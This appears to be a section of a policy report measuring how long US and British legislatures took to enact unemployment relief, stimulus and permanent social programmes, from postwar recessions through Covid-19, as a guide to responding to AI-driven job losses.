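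| Recession began | Extension signed | Months between | Recession ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1948 | None | – | October 1949 |
| July 1953 | None | – | May 1954 |
| August 1957 | 4 June 1958 | 10 | April 1958 |
| April 1960 | 24 March 1961 | 11 | February 1961 |
| December 1969 | 29 December 1971 | 24 | November 1970 |
| November 1973 | 31 December 1974 | 13 | March 1975 |
| January 1980 | None | – | July 1980 |
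| July 1981 | 3 September 1982 | 14 | November 1982 |
| July 1990 | 15 November 1991 | 16 | March 1991 |
| March 2001 | 9 March 2002 | 12 | November 2001 |
| December 2007 | 30 June 2008 | 6 | June 2009 |

The eight lags average just over 13 months. Most of these programmes opened within three weeks of the president's signature, and the slowest took about a month, so nearly all the delay came before the signing.

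Five of the eight laws came after the recession had ended. They could still help, because unemployment often keeps rising after output starts to recover. The 1991 law, for instance, came eight months after the recession ended but eight months before unemployment peaked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* (2014). Few people need an extension in the first six months of a recession, because regular benefits usually cover 26 weeks. If an extension is due six months into a recession, the 2008 law was roughly on time and the other seven were four to eighteen months late.

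Late laws usually let people claim even if their regular benefits had run out earlier, but this did not make up for the months they had gone without. The 1958 programme was open to anyone whose benefits had run out since July 1957, but Lake explains that it paid only for weeks of unemployment that began after 19 June 1958. Someone whose benefits ended in September 1957 could have gone nine months without any.

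The longest lag in the table is 24 months, but the actual wait was somewhat shorter because Congress had already created the permanent extended benefits programme in August 1970, and states could start using it that October.

Congress passed an extension of unemployment benefits on 2 August 1991, but President George H. W. Bush held up the money. He signed the bill without declaring the budget emergency that it required before any money could be spent, so nobody received anything. He vetoed a second bill on 1 October and signed a third on 15 November. The Congressional Research Service counts 13 months from the start of the recession to the August law, but jobless workers waited 16 months for a law that paid benefits.

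Congress passed no such extension in the recessions that began in 1948, 1953 and 1980, but Taylor and O'Sullivan find no action in those that began in 1980, 1981 and 1990. If either kind of measure counts as a response, and the earlier one sets the date where Congress passed both, only the six-month recession of 1980 had no response. The lags for the other ten recessions, in order, are 11, 9, 8, 11, 20, 13, 14, 16, 4 and 6 months, an average of 11.2.

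The choice of definition therefore changes the average by only a few months, but it greatly changes how often Congress appears to have done nothing. The better definition depends on what the law was meant to achieve. In September 1982 Congress added six to ten weeks of unemployment benefits, depending on the state. This did little for an economy with 10 per cent unemployment, but it gave workers who had run out of benefits the kind of help they needed.

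### How much of the delay was recognition

One possible date for the end of the recognition lag is NBER's formal announcement that a recession has started, which it has made for each recession since 1980. Another is the first month in which at least a million more people were unemployed than a year earlier, as calculated by the Congressional Research Service. The table gives the number of months from the start of each recession to these two dates and to the signing of a benefit extension.

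| Recession began | Unemployment up by a million | NBER announcement | Extension signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 3 | 5 | – |
| July 1981 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| July 1990 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| March 2001 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| December 2007 | 3 | 12 | 6 |

In the recessions that began in 1981, 1990 and 2001, the lags before an extension totalled 42 months. If lawmakers recognised each recession only when NBER announced it, recognition took 23 of those months and the decision took 19. If rising unemployment was enough to convince them, recognition took 13 months and the decision took 29. Recognition therefore accounted for between about a third and just over half of the delay.

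The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because NBER's committee waits until the data leave little doubt before it announces a recession. It announced the 1990 recession in April 1991, a month after the recession had ended. In 2008 Congress extended benefits five months before the announcement, so the announcement date cannot be when lawmakers recognised the problem. The unemployment count is also an imperfect marker, because a million more people out of work can still look like a mild slowdown, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a recession's severity often becomes clear only after several quarters.

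For the earlier recessions, presidents' statements roughly indicate when they knew the economy was in recession. In June 1949, seven months into a recession, President Truman was still asking for a tax increase to control inflation. Eisenhower acknowledged the 1957 recession in January 1958, after five months, and signed the benefit extension five months later. In January 1961, nine months into the next recession, Eisenhower conceded only a "leveling out" of the economy. Kennedy took office that month and signed an extension in March. Presidents have political reasons not to admit to a recession, so these dates may reflect their willingness to act more than what they knew.

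An AI shock might not lead NBER to declare a recession, so a legislature that waited for an official recession before helping displaced workers might never act. NBER looks for a broad decline in activity, including output, incomes and employment. If companies replaced workers while producing more, output could keep growing while employment fell. The American economy in late 2026 shows a mild version of this pattern. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) reports that output grew at an annual rate of 4.2 per cent in the third quarter and notes a continuing gap between output and the labour market indicators.

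### Two stimulus laws for one recession

Congress passed two large stimulus laws in response to the recession that began in December 2007. President Bush signed the first, and President Obama signed the second a year and four days later.

| | Economic Stimulus Act | Recovery Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 13 February 2008 | 17 February 2009 |
| Months after the recession began | 2 | 14 |
| Size | $152 billion | $831 billion |
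| Main contents | Tax rebates | Tax cuts, infrastructure, health, energy, education, benefits |

Lawmakers passed the first law before anyone could be sure there was a recession. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* still listed March 2001 as the latest economic peak, and the committee did not announce the new recession until 1 December 2008. Rebates were also easy to agree on because the government had sent similar cheques in 1975 and 2001. Most taxpayers received up to $600 each, plus $300 per dependent child.

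Much of the damage that the Recovery Act addressed had not yet happened in early 2008, which is partly why the act appears to have taken seven times as long. It became law five months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 and set off a financial panic. Those five months included a presidential election and a change of president, and Obama signed the act 28 days after taking office.

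A lag measured to the first action makes the response to this recession look faster than it was. The 2008 law provided only 15 per cent of the two laws' combined $983 billion. If each law's lag counts in proportion to its size, the average is

(2 × 152 + 14 × 831) / 983 ≈ 12.1 months

and this still runs only to the signatures. Taylor and O'Sullivan report that the Recovery Act delivered just $180 billion in spending and tax reductions in 2009. Some of it moved much faster than the rest. An extra $25 a week for people on unemployment benefits applied from 22 February, five days after Obama signed the law.

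The faster legislators act in such cases, the smaller the measure they pass may be. Early in a shock, they can agree on a modest measure because nobody knows how bad things will get, and then have to vote again once they find out. The extension of unemployment benefits in June 2008 offered 13 extra weeks. Congress amended or renewed it in eleven further laws, and by late 2009 it offered up to 53 extra weeks.

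Several renewals came late, even though it was widely known by then that unemployment was high. For example, the programme's authority lapsed on 30 May 2010, and Obama did not sign a renewal until 22 July. The renewal was retroactive, so people could claim for the weeks they had missed, but only after a gap of more than seven weeks. Each time a temporary law expires, claimants risk another wait while legislators decide whether to renew it.

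### What so few cases can support

Eight lags are a small sample, and those in Taylor and O'Sullivan range from 4 months to 20. Their standard deviation is 5.3 months. If they were independent draws from a stable, roughly normal process, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average would be

10.9 ± 2.36 × 5.3/√8, or roughly 6 to 15 months

The corresponding range for the next recession alone would be zero to about 24 months. Even this range is more precise than the data justify, because Congress, the economy and attitudes to deficits all changed a great deal over six decades.

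Averages of enacted laws understate the wait because they leave out recessions without action, and this one leaves out three. A median can include those three if they are ranked as having longer waits than all the others. In Taylor and O'Sullivan's series, counting all eleven recessions instead of only the eight with action raises the median from 10 months to 13. For benefit extensions, the median rises from 12.5 months to 14.

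| | Average, recessions with action | Median, recessions with action | Median, all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stimulus action | 10.9 | 10 | 13 |
| Benefit extension | 13.3 | 12.5 | 14 |

However, ranking every case of inaction as a very long delay may slightly exaggerate the problem, because Congress can fail to act for different reasons. It may have run out of time in the 1980 recession, which lasted only six months, whereas President Reagan rejected this kind of stimulus on principle. But the medians that include inaction are a better guide for someone who loses a job at the start of a recession, because that person cannot know whether Congress will act at all.

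Hall (2023), in *Fifteen Years of Aggressive Discretionary Fiscal Policy*, examines the whole federal budget, which avoids having to choose a first action. He removes interest payments and the automatic effects of the business cycle from the yearly balance and treats the rest as discretionary policy. The correlation between this measure and the economy's distance from full capacity was close to zero (0.09) from 1965 to 2007, but 0.55 from 2008 to 2021. This supports the view that Congress has responded more strongly to downturns since 2008, though annual figures cannot show how many months Congress took to respond.

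Hall's totals for individual recessions are less convincing, because he adds up each year's balance rather than the change in it. By his figures, the adjusted balance went from a surplus of 3.7 per cent of GDP in 2000 to a deficit of 1.7 per cent in 2004. Most economists would call this shift a large stimulus, but his total for the 2001 recession is close to zero.

These averages don't apply to permanent redistributive programmes, because nearly all the measures they cover were one-off payments, temporary benefits, tax cuts or public works, and many were small. Recessions did occasionally lead to lasting changes. In September 1954, 14 months after a recession began and four months after it ended, Congress brought federal civilian employees into unemployment insurance, which made 3.9 million more workers eligible. But Labor Department officials had been considering the change for several years,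 and it only added people to an existing programme.

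## How long permanent social programmes have taken

When Congress brought federal employees into unemployment insurance in 1954, the programme already had a tax, offices and rules. A new permanent programme has none of these and takes much longer to start. Four attempts show how that time was spent: the US Social Security Act of 1935, the national insurance system that followed Britain's Beveridge Report of 1942, President Nixon's Family Assistance Plan of 1969, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which extended health insurance to millions of Americans. The Family Assistance Plan would have guaranteed an income to every poor family with children, but it never became law.

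The Social Security Act has two rows in the table because its pensions and its unemployment insurance started at different times. Both rows begin with the stock market crash. The other programmes did not respond to a single economic shock, so their rows begin when a government took up the question.

| Programme | Start | First official plan | Bill | Signature | First regular payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
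| US old-age pensions | October 1929, crash | January 1935 | January 1935 | August 1935 | January 1940 |
| US unemployment insurance | October 1929, crash | January 1935 | January 1935 | August 1935 | January 1938 |
| British national insurance | June 1941, committee appointed | November 1942 | January 1946 | August 1946 | July 1948 |
| Family Assistance Plan | January 1968, commission appointed | August 1969 | October 1969 | – | – |
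| Affordable Care Act | January 2009, Obama takes office | June 2009 | July 2009 | March 2010 | January 2014 |

These dates give the following lags in months:

| Programme | Start to plan | Plan to bill | Bill to signature | Signature to payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US old-age pensions | 63 | 0 | 7 | 53 | 123 |
| US unemployment insurance | 63 | 0 | 7 | 29 | 99 |
| British national insurance | 17 | 38 | 7 | 23 | 85 |
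| Family Assistance Plan | 19 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Affordable Care Act | 5 | 1 | 8 | 46 | 60 |

Every bill that passed took seven or eight months from introduction to signature. This consistency is partly a result of selection, because an American bill that doesn't pass within its two-year Congress is excluded from the comparison. Total times vary more and depend on the starting date. For example, counting from the outbreak of war in September 1939 would add 21 months to the British figure.

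It is more useful to count from the day a government with a large majority committed itself to the programme. President Roosevelt promised Congress a social insurance plan on 8 June 1934 and signed the Social Security Act 14 months later. Britain's Labour Party took office in July 1945, and its National Insurance Act became law 12 months later. President Obama signed the Affordable Care Act 14 months after his inauguration. After these laws passed, people waited between two and four and a half years for regular payments or coverage. Medicare coverage began unusually quickly, 11 months after enactment, partly because Social Security already had records of most of the people Medicare would cover.

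### The Social Security Act

No federal plan for old-age insurance appeared until more than five years after the 1929 crash. President Hoover, who opposed direct federal aid to individuals, was in office for the first 41 months. Roosevelt succeeded him in March 1933 and dealt with emergency relief first. In June 1934 he set up the Committee on Economic Security, a group of senior officials under Labor Secretary Frances Perkins, to design a permanent system. The committee reported after 200 days, and its bill reached Congress two days later. Congress took 209 days to pass it. *Fifty Years Ago* (Price, 1985) points out that the two stages took almost the same time.

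The committee could work quickly because it had schemes to copy. More than 20 countries already had social insurance, according to DeWitt (2010), and Germany had created its pension system in 1889. Thirty American states had old-age pensions, though these reached only about 3 per cent of elderly people and paid an average of 65 cents a day. Wisconsin had passed an unemployment insurance law in January 1932.

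More radical proposals also helped the committee's plan. Francis Townsend, a California doctor, wanted the government to pay everyone over 60 $200 a month, about twice what the average working American earned. Millions of older people joined campaigns for this and similar schemes. Brown, an adviser to the committee, recalled that the idea attracted normally conservative people in rural areas. Roosevelt told Perkins that Congress could not withstand the pressure unless the government offered a real old-age insurance system.

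Divisions within business weakened organised opposition to the bill. The National Association of Manufacturers and the US Chamber of Commerce fought it, but Domhoff finds strong support among leaders of Standard Oil of New Jersey and General Electric. Democrats also held nearly three-quarters of the seats in each chamber. The House passed the bill by more than ten to one and the Senate by 77 votes to 6.

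The longest hold-up in Congress was over private pensions. The Senate adopted an amendment from Senator Bennett Clark that would have let firms opt out if their own pension plans were at least as generous as the government's, but the House rejected it. Negotiators from the two chambers began work on 20 June and did not agree to drop the amendment until 8 August (Cohen, *Chronological Summary of Activities of the Committee on Economic Security*).

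Roosevelt signed the Act's several programmes into law on the same day, but they started paying at very different times. The dates below come from the Social Security Administration's *Chronology*.

| Part of the Act | First payments | Months after signature |
|---|---|---|
| Federal grants for state aid to the elderly poor, blind people and needy children | February 1936 | 6 |
| Unemployment insurance in Wisconsin | August 1936 | 12 |
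| Unemployment insurance in 22 more states | January 1938 | 29 |
| Unemployment insurance in all 51 jurisdictions | July 1939 | 47 |
| Monthly old-age pensions | January 1940 | 53 |

The grants came first because they added federal money to assistance that many states already provided. They arrived within six months even though Senator Huey Long's filibuster on an unrelated matter had blocked the Social Security Board's start-up funds. Officials kept the board going in the meantime by treating it as a research project of the federal relief agency, according to Price.

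Unemployment insurance took longer because each state had to pass its own law and build up a fund from employers' taxes. The federal tax credit gave states a strong reason to act, and Illinois, the last state to do so, passed its law in June 1937. When 22 states began paying benefits in January 1938, more than eight years had passed since the 1929 crash, and the country was eight months into another recession.

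Pensions took even longer, largely because of how they were financed. Roosevelt insisted that payroll taxes cover the whole cost, because he feared that drawing on general revenue would let lawmakers spend without limit. Workers therefore had to contribute before they could collect a pension. Contributions began in January 1937, and the Act set the first monthly payments for 1942, though Congress later brought them forward by two years. According to the Social Security Administration's *A Brief History* (2005), the first monthly cheque went to Ida May Fuller on 31 January 1940. Officials needed some of this time anyway to issue more than 35 million Social Security cards, but a pension paid from general taxation could have started sooner.

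### The Beveridge reforms

Britain had had compulsory health and unemployment insurance since 1911. In June 1941 the wartime coalition asked a committee under the economist William Beveridge to survey these and related schemes. *Social Insurance and Allied Services* (Beveridge, 1942) proposed a single system covering the whole population. He argued that a revolutionary moment was "a time for revolutions, not for patching". Parliament received the report on 24 November 1942, according to The National Archives' *The Beveridge Report and the foundations of the Welfare State* (2017).

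The Beveridge report was very popular, but more than three years passed before a national insurance bill appeared. Early in 1943 a committee of ministers took less than three weeks to agree on decisions that the main parties could support. But the Treasury worried about the cost, and the government would not commit itself to carrying out the plan, which nearly caused a political crisis during a three-day Commons debate that February. Only family allowances became law before the 1945 election. Labour promised to act on Beveridge's recommendations, won the election with a majority of about 145 seats, and introduced the national insurance bill within six months.

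Britain took three years longer than the United States to get from an official plan to a signed law, even though a British government with a majority faces few veto players. The wartime coalition had the votes to pass the plan at any time, but its members disagreed about the cost and about whether to make such promises before the war ended. Labour enacted the plan after winning a majority because its leaders wanted the programme.

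The full system started 23 months after the Act, on 5 July 1948. As in the United States, people already on file benefited sooner, with existing pensioners receiving the new higher rate from October 1946.

### The Family Assistance Plan

The Family Assistance Plan drew on the negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman had popularised in 1962. Under such a tax, people with incomes below a certain level receive money from the government instead of paying tax. In January 1968 President Johnson appointed a commission to study the idea, and that May more than 1,200 economists signed a letter calling for guaranteed incomes. Nixon announced the plan on 8 August 1969. It would have given a family of four with no other income $1,600 a year, about $10,600 in 2020 prices. American welfare at the time went mainly to single mothers without jobs, and the plan would have extended it to poor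 couples in work (Nixon Library, 2023).

*Guaranteed Income* (Guerra-Pujol, 2020) traces the bill through Congress. In the House it went to Wilbur Mills, the Democratic chairman of the Ways and Means Committee, who ended public hearings after a month, rewrote the bill in private to send more federal money to the states, and brought it to the floor under a rule that allowed no amendments. The House passed it by 243 votes to 155 on 16 April 1970, six and a half months after its introduction. Members from the former Confederate states opposed it by 79 to 17, so the other members supported it by 226 to 76.

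In the Senate the bill went to the Finance Committee, whose chairman, Russell Long of Louisiana, believed it would discourage work. Senator John Williams pointed out that families on the plan could also receive health care, food stamps and public housing, and would lose some of these benefits entirely once their earnings passed a limit. A family whose housing and health care were worth $1,000 a year could end up $999 worse off by earning one dollar too many. Guerra-Pujol considers Williams's own figures misleading but accepts that the problem existed. Removing it would have meant either abolishing the other benefits, which Democrats would not accept, or withdrawing them gradually, which would have cost more.

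Long suspended the hearings on their third day and told the administration to revise the bill. The revised bill cost more, and Long then called witnesses until September. On 20 November the committee rejected it by 10 votes to 6. Liberals who thought $1,600 was too little and conservatives who thought the plan was too expensive had both turned against it. In December supporters tried to attach the plan to a Social Security bill on the Senate floor, but disputes over foreign aid and import quotas used up the remaining time.

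Guerra-Pujol blames Long for the plan's failure. The strongest evidence is an estimate by Daniel Patrick Moynihan, Nixon's adviser on the plan, that at least 60 senators would have voted for it if it had reached the floor. Moynihan was one of the plan's main advocates, so he may have been too hopeful. Nixon's commitment was also doubtful. In July 1970 his chief of staff wrote in a diary that Nixon wanted Democrats to defeat the plan while he appeared to fight for it, because he thought the country could not afford it.

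A second attempt in 1971 raised the guarantee to $2,400. The House passed this bill too, but the Finance Committee rejected the plan again, and Michelmore notes that by then the administration had disowned it. One part of the wider bill survived as Supplemental Security Income, which Congress created in October 1972 and which has guaranteed a minimum income to poor elderly, blind or disabled people since January 1974. Congress was therefore willing to guarantee incomes only for people it did not expect to work. This is a discouraging precedent for a guaranteed income after an AI shock, since most of the people who needed it would be of working age.

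### The Affordable Care Act

Obama's advisers could learn from the failure of President Clinton's 1993 health plan. Clinton's administration had written its own bill, whereas Obama set out broad aims and left the details to Congress. In March 2009, three House committee chairmen agreed to work on a single proposal, partly to avoid the rivalries that had hampered Clinton's plan (Cannan 2013, *A Legislative History of the Affordable Care Act*). They published a draft on 19 June and introduced a bill on 14 July.

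Conservative Democrats in the House held out for a cheaper bill, and the full House did not vote until 7 November. The Senate passed its own version on 24 December. Democrats and their allies there had exactly the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, so each senator in the group could demand concessions. Ben Nelson of Nebraska, for example, obtained limits on abortion coverage and extra federal health funding for his state.

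On 19 January 2010 a Republican won a special election in Massachusetts, and Democrats lost the 60th Senate vote they needed to overcome a filibuster. House Democrats disliked parts of the Senate's health care bill, but the Senate could no longer pass a revised version in the usual way. The House therefore passed the Senate's bill unchanged, and both chambers made the agreed corrections in a second bill under reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority in the Senate. This was possible because House Democrats had insisted on including reconciliation instructions in the spring 2009 budget resolution, in case they failed to win Republican support. Otherwise, Congress would have had to pass a new budget resolution first.

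Much of the preparation for the Affordable Care Act came before the 14 months between President Obama's inauguration and his signing of the law. Congressional committees held many hearings on health care in 2007 and 2008, when President George W. Bush was unlikely to sign a comprehensive reform. Max Baucus, chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, published a detailed plan eight days after the 2008 election. Massachusetts had run a similar system since 2006. Representative John Dingell, who introduced the House's final bill, and his father had between them proposed health care bills in 27 consecutive Congresses.

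The Affordable Care Act's main coverage provisions took effect in January 2014, almost four years after Obama signed the law. States and federal officials needed time to set up new insurance marketplaces, but lawmakers also had a reason to start late, since this reduced the law's estimated cost over its first ten years. Simpler provisions took effect much earlier. From September 2010, for instance, insurers had to let young adults stay on their parents' plans until age 26.

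### Whether crises produce permanent programmes

These histories partly support the common belief that governments create permanent redistribution mainly in response to crises. A crisis can show that existing arrangements don't work. When the Depression began, fewer than 10 per cent of American workers had a private pension, and state schemes were tiny. A crisis can also bring in a new government with a large majority, as the Depression did in the United States in 1932. The Second World War helped Labour win its first majority in 1945 by making people familiar with extensive state control and unwilling to return to the conditions of the 1930s.

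The Depression did not lead to public health insurance, even though it left millions of people unable to pay a doctor. The Committee on Economic Security omitted health insurance from its bill, and the American Medical Association called an emergency meeting in February 1935 to oppose any compulsory scheme. Separate health insurance bills in 1935 and 1939 both failed. The same president and congressional majority enacted pensions and unemployment insurance during the same crisis, but not health insurance, where the opposition was better organised.

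Smaller crises have had even less effect. None of the eleven American recessions between 1948 and 2009 led directly to a new permanent programme on the scale of Social Security. One recession began two months after the Family Assistance bill was introduced and ended in the month the Finance Committee rejected it. The Affordable Care Act passed soon after a severe recession, but Democrats had been preparing it since before the financial panic of 2008.

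DeWitt calls the Depression the "triggering event" for Social Security and argues that the underlying reason was the insecurity of depending on wages in an industrial economy. This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that crises alone create programmes, since all three successes drew on earlier laws and on proposals that experts had discussed for decades. Preparation alone was not enough either. Proposals for a guaranteed income continued from the Johnson administration to the Carter administration, but Congress never adopted one for the general population, according to a review of Brian Steensland's history of the subject (Econlib 2018).

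Four well-known cases cannot show how often such attempts succeed or how long they typically take, because people remember successes better than bills that failed in committee. They also cannot show which conditions caused success. In all three cases that produced a law, the governing party had a large majority and working schemes to copy. When the Family Assistance Plan was proposed, the president's party controlled neither chamber, and the plan's closest model was a small experiment still under way in New Jersey. The plan also offered money to working-age people who had paid no contributions. Any of these differences might explain its failure. The cases are more useful for disproving general rules. For example, the failure of health insurance in the 1930s shows that a severe crisis and a large majority do not guarantee a programme.

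### Permanent and temporary measures under the same government

Comparing permanent and temporary laws passed under the same president removes some of these differences. Roosevelt and Obama each took office during an economic crisis, with large majorities in Congress, and signed a temporary relief law before a permanent programme.

| President | Temporary law | Days from inauguration to signature | Permanent law | Days from inauguration to signature |
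|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt | Federal Emergency Relief Act, May 1933 | 69 | Social Security Act, August 1935 | 893 |
| Obama | Recovery Act, February 2009 | 28 | Affordable Care Act, March 2010 | 427 |

The permanent law took about 13 times as long as the temporary one under Roosevelt and 15 times as long under Obama. Part of Roosevelt's gap reflects his priorities, since he did not ask for a permanent plan until June 1934. Obama's case is a fairer test because work on both laws was under way when he took office. The Recovery Act temporarily paid 65 per cent of the health insurance premiums of many laid-off workers who kept their employer's plan, a year before Congress could agree on a permanent subsidy.

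Some permanent programmes have passed without such delays. Congress created extended benefits in August 1970, while the Family Assistance Plan was stuck in the Finance Committee. Extended benefits went to people who had already qualified for unemployment insurance, through offices that already paid them. The Family Assistance Plan would have created a new group of recipients and a new role for the federal government. This difference suggests that novelty is at least as big an obstacle as permanence, and that a permanent change for displaced workers would probably pass faster as an addition to unemployment insurance than as a separate programme.

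Temporary relief can also support people while they wait for a permanent programme. The Social Welfare History Project's *The Roosevelt Administration and Social Security* reports that the emergency relief programme of 1933 was helping nearly 750,000 people over 65, years before the first monthly pensions were paid. This relief did not prevent a permanent system, although it might have weakened demand for one, as the war of attrition model implies. Roosevelt wanted to end federal emergency relief, which gave him a reason to replace it with a lasting programme.

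If a government responded to sudden AI job losses at the pace of these three successes, it would need 12 to 14 months to pass a new permanent programme and at least another two years to start regular payments. Temporary benefits would have to last about three years to cover that time. Congress usually grants them for much shorter periods, so it would probably have to renew them several times.

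## The Covid-19 response, the fastest large case

In March 2020 Congress wrote and passed what was then the largest relief law in American history in less than two weeks, even though Republicans held the presidency and the Senate and Democrats held the House. The same leaders then took from May until December to agree on another large relief law. The institutions were the same both times, so comparing the two episodes helps separate the effect of institutions from the effect of changing circumstances.

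The table lists the main relief laws of the period. The costs are Congressional Budget Office estimates of how much each law would add to deficits, collected by Dynan and Elmendorf (2025) in *Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers*. The October 2025 draft of their paper misprints the date of the CARES Act as 7 March, but President Trump signed it on 27 March.

| Law | Signed | Cost in $ billion | Days since previous law |
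|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus Preparedness and Response Supplemental Appropriations Act | 6 March 2020 | 8 | – |
| Families First Coronavirus Response Act | 18 March 2020 | 192 | 12 |
| CARES Act | 27 March 2020 | 1,721 | 9 |
| Paycheck Protection Program and Health Care Enhancement Act | 24 April 2020 | 483 | 28 |
| Relief sections of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021 | 27 December 2020 | 868 | 247 |
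| American Rescue Plan Act | 11 March 2021 | 1,856 | 74 |

Together these laws cost about 23 per cent of a year's pre-pandemic output, roughly twice the share that Congress spent on the recession of 2007 to 2009. The usual figure for the CARES Act, $2.2 trillion, is higher than the table's mainly because it includes loans that the government expected to recover.

### Eight days from draft to signature

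The first American tested positive for the virus on 20 January 2020, but Congress passed no relief until March. The law of 6 March paid for vaccines and other health measures. The law of 18 March funded sick leave and gave state unemployment agencies an extra $1 billion for administration. By then cities and states were closing schools and restaurants, and the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, had warned Republican senators that unemployment could reach 20 per cent without action.

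Senate Republicans published their first text of the CARES Act on 19 March. ProPublica's *S.3548* (2020) lists six cosponsors for the bill, all Republicans. Majority leader Mitch McConnell told the Senate six days later that committee chairmen had put the bill's policies together in a couple of days (McConnell 2020, *McConnell on Bipartisan Coronavirus Relief*). After the chairmen finished, he set up working groups from both parties, which rewrote the unemployment provisions over the weekend.

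The Democrats still had enough votes to block the bill, and they did so because they wanted more money for hospitals and the unemployed and closer supervision of a $500 billion fund for large companies. A motion to advance the bill failed by 47 votes to 47 on Sunday 22 March, short of the 60 it needed, and a second attempt failed by 49 to 46 the next day. The debate appears in the Congressional Record as *Middle Class Health Benefits Tax Repeal Act of 2019* (2020) because the Senate was using an old tax bill to carry the legislation. Party leaders announced a deal at about 1.30 a.m. on Wednesday 25 March.

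Four Republican senators then objected that the new unemployment benefits would pay some people more than their jobs had. Bernie Sanders threatened to hold up the help for companies if the four got their way. The leaders allowed a vote on an amendment to cap the benefits. The amendment failed, and the Senate passed the bill that night by 96 votes to 0. The House approved it by voice vote on 27 March, and Trump signed it the same day.

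Most of the bargaining added provisions to the bill. McConnell's original package was worth about $1 trillion and favoured cash payments, while Democrats preferred unemployment benefits, so the final law included large amounts of both. The government borrowed the money, so nobody had to agree on who would pay, which is the dispute that causes delay in the war of attrition model.

The recognition lag was also almost zero. Dynan and Elmendorf point out that everyone could see large parts of the economy closing before the official data showed any loss of production or jobs. The Labor Department published the record 3.3 million unemployment claims on 26 March, a day after the Senate had voted. A legislature waiting for the unemployment rate to jump would not have acted until 8 May, when the department reported a rate of 14.7 per cent for April.

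The first one-off payments reached bank accounts in mid-April, about a month after Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March and two months after the economy peaked in February. The fastest response to any of the eleven earlier recessions took four months.

### What Congress enlarged and what it created

Most of the measures that paid households had a recent precedent.

| Measure in the CARES Act | What it built on |
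|---|---|
| One-off payments of up to $1,200 per adult and $500 per child | Tax rebates of 2001 and 2008 |
| An extra $600 a week for people on unemployment benefits, until late July | An extra $25 a week in 2009 and 2010 |
| 13 extra weeks of unemployment benefits | 13 extra weeks in the June 2008 law |
| Up to 39 weeks of benefits for people outside unemployment insurance, such as the self-employed | No precedent in 2008 or 2009; rules adapted from a programme for victims of disasters |
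| Loans to small firms that the government would forgive if they kept their staff | Existing small-business loans, but forgiveness on this scale was new |

Isaacs and Whittaker confirm that Congress offered the self-employed nothing comparable after 2007. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, the new programme for them, is the best evidence that Congress can create, within days, an entitlement for people whom no unemployment agency has on file. Its drafters copied the administrative rules for disasters, which did not always suit a pandemic. For example, states could not forgive overpayments that were not the claimant's fault until Congress changed the rules in December.

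All these measures were temporary. Evermore (2026) notes that bipartisan commissions had recommended permanent reforms in 1980 and 1996, but argues that by March 2020 it was too late to consider them. Her brief, *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, was written for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for wider unemployment insurance. This history complicates Kingdon's view that a ready proposal succeeds when a policy window opens, because in a sudden emergency agencies must also be able to start it at once. The commissions' proposals had been ready for decades, but most needed changes to state laws and computer systems that nobody could make in a few weeks.

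### The deadlock after May

The HEROES Act, a $3 trillion bill that the House passed on 15 May, would have continued the extra $600 a week into 2021. Senate Republicans first wanted to see how the existing money was working. The $600 payments stopped in the last week of July. In early August the two sides were discussing a compromise of $400 a week, but according to Evermore, key White House negotiators then left for their holidays.

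On 8 August Trump tried to act without Congress by ordering a weekly supplement of $400, with $300 to come from federal disaster funds and $100 from the states. The states had no money for their share, so the administration let them count benefits they were already paying. By 5 September the funds had run out, and fewer than half the states had started the programme. A president could therefore shorten the decision lag with an order, but only while he could find money that Congress had already approved for something else.

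In October the House passed a smaller bill of $2.2 trillion, and the administration offered $1.8 trillion. Nancy Pelosi, the House speaker, thought the offer was too low, while McConnell wanted about $500 billion. After the election the parties settled on roughly $900 billion, and Congress passed the law on 21 December. Trump signed it on 27 December, the day after the last week of benefits under the CARES Act's remaining unemployment programmes ended in most states. The law added $300 a week to unemployment benefits. People out of work since the summer had gone five months with no federal supplement except whatever they received from Trump's short-lived programme.

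The December relief law was signed 226 days after the House passed the HEROES Act, whereas the CARES Act was signed eight days after its first Senate text. The later law took longer because there was less pressure to act, not because there were more veto players, since the same president, Senate majority and speaker took part in both. Unemployment had fallen from 14.7 per cent in April to 6.7 per cent in November, and the first laws had protected many people from the worst of the damage. Some Republicans now saw the benefits themselves as one reason people were not returning to work. The approaching election also gave each party hope of better terms later.

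The outcome partly fits the prediction that whichever side suffers more from a delay accepts worse terms. In December the Democrats accepted half of what the administration had offered in October. But McConnell might have blocked the larger offer in the Senate anyway, and three months later the Democrats got most of what they wanted.

### The American Rescue Plan

Two run-off elections in Georgia on 5 January 2021 gave Democrats 50 Senate seats and, with the vice-president's casting vote, control of the chamber. President-elect Joe Biden published a $1.9 trillion plan nine days later. By 5 February, both chambers had adopted the budget resolution needed for reconciliation. The House bill was introduced on 24 February and passed three days later. The Senate passed its version by 50 votes to 49 on 6 March, and Biden signed the bill into law on 11 March.

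The American Rescue Plan took 56 days from Biden's proposal to signature. That count reflects the time reconciliation took better than the 15 days from introduction to signature, which make the law look almost as fast as the CARES Act. The unemployment programmes extended in December were due to expire on 14 March, and that deadline helped speed the law's passage. No Republican voted for it, so its speed depended on the Democrats, who had exactly enough votes, staying together. Every Democratic senator could therefore make demands, and the Senate stopped for most of 5 March while Joe Manchin of West Virginia negotiated over unemployment benefits. The supplement stayed at $300 instead of rising to the $400 Biden had proposed, and it ended in September.

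The law also raised the child tax credit to as much as $3,600 a year and paid half of it in monthly instalments from July to December 2021. Many Democrats hoped that families would come to rely on the payments and that Congress would make them permanent. The House voted in November to continue them for another year, but Manchin announced in December that he would oppose the bill, and the payments stopped. Democrats had passed the temporary version within weeks but could not renew it with the same majority and the same procedure.

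By then prices were rising quickly, and Manchin gave this as one of his reasons. Dynan and Elmendorf report that many observers thought the pandemic stimulus had been too large, but they find that its effect on inflation depends on uncertain assumptions. Voters' dislike of that inflation could make legislators more cautious about passing another very large law quickly.

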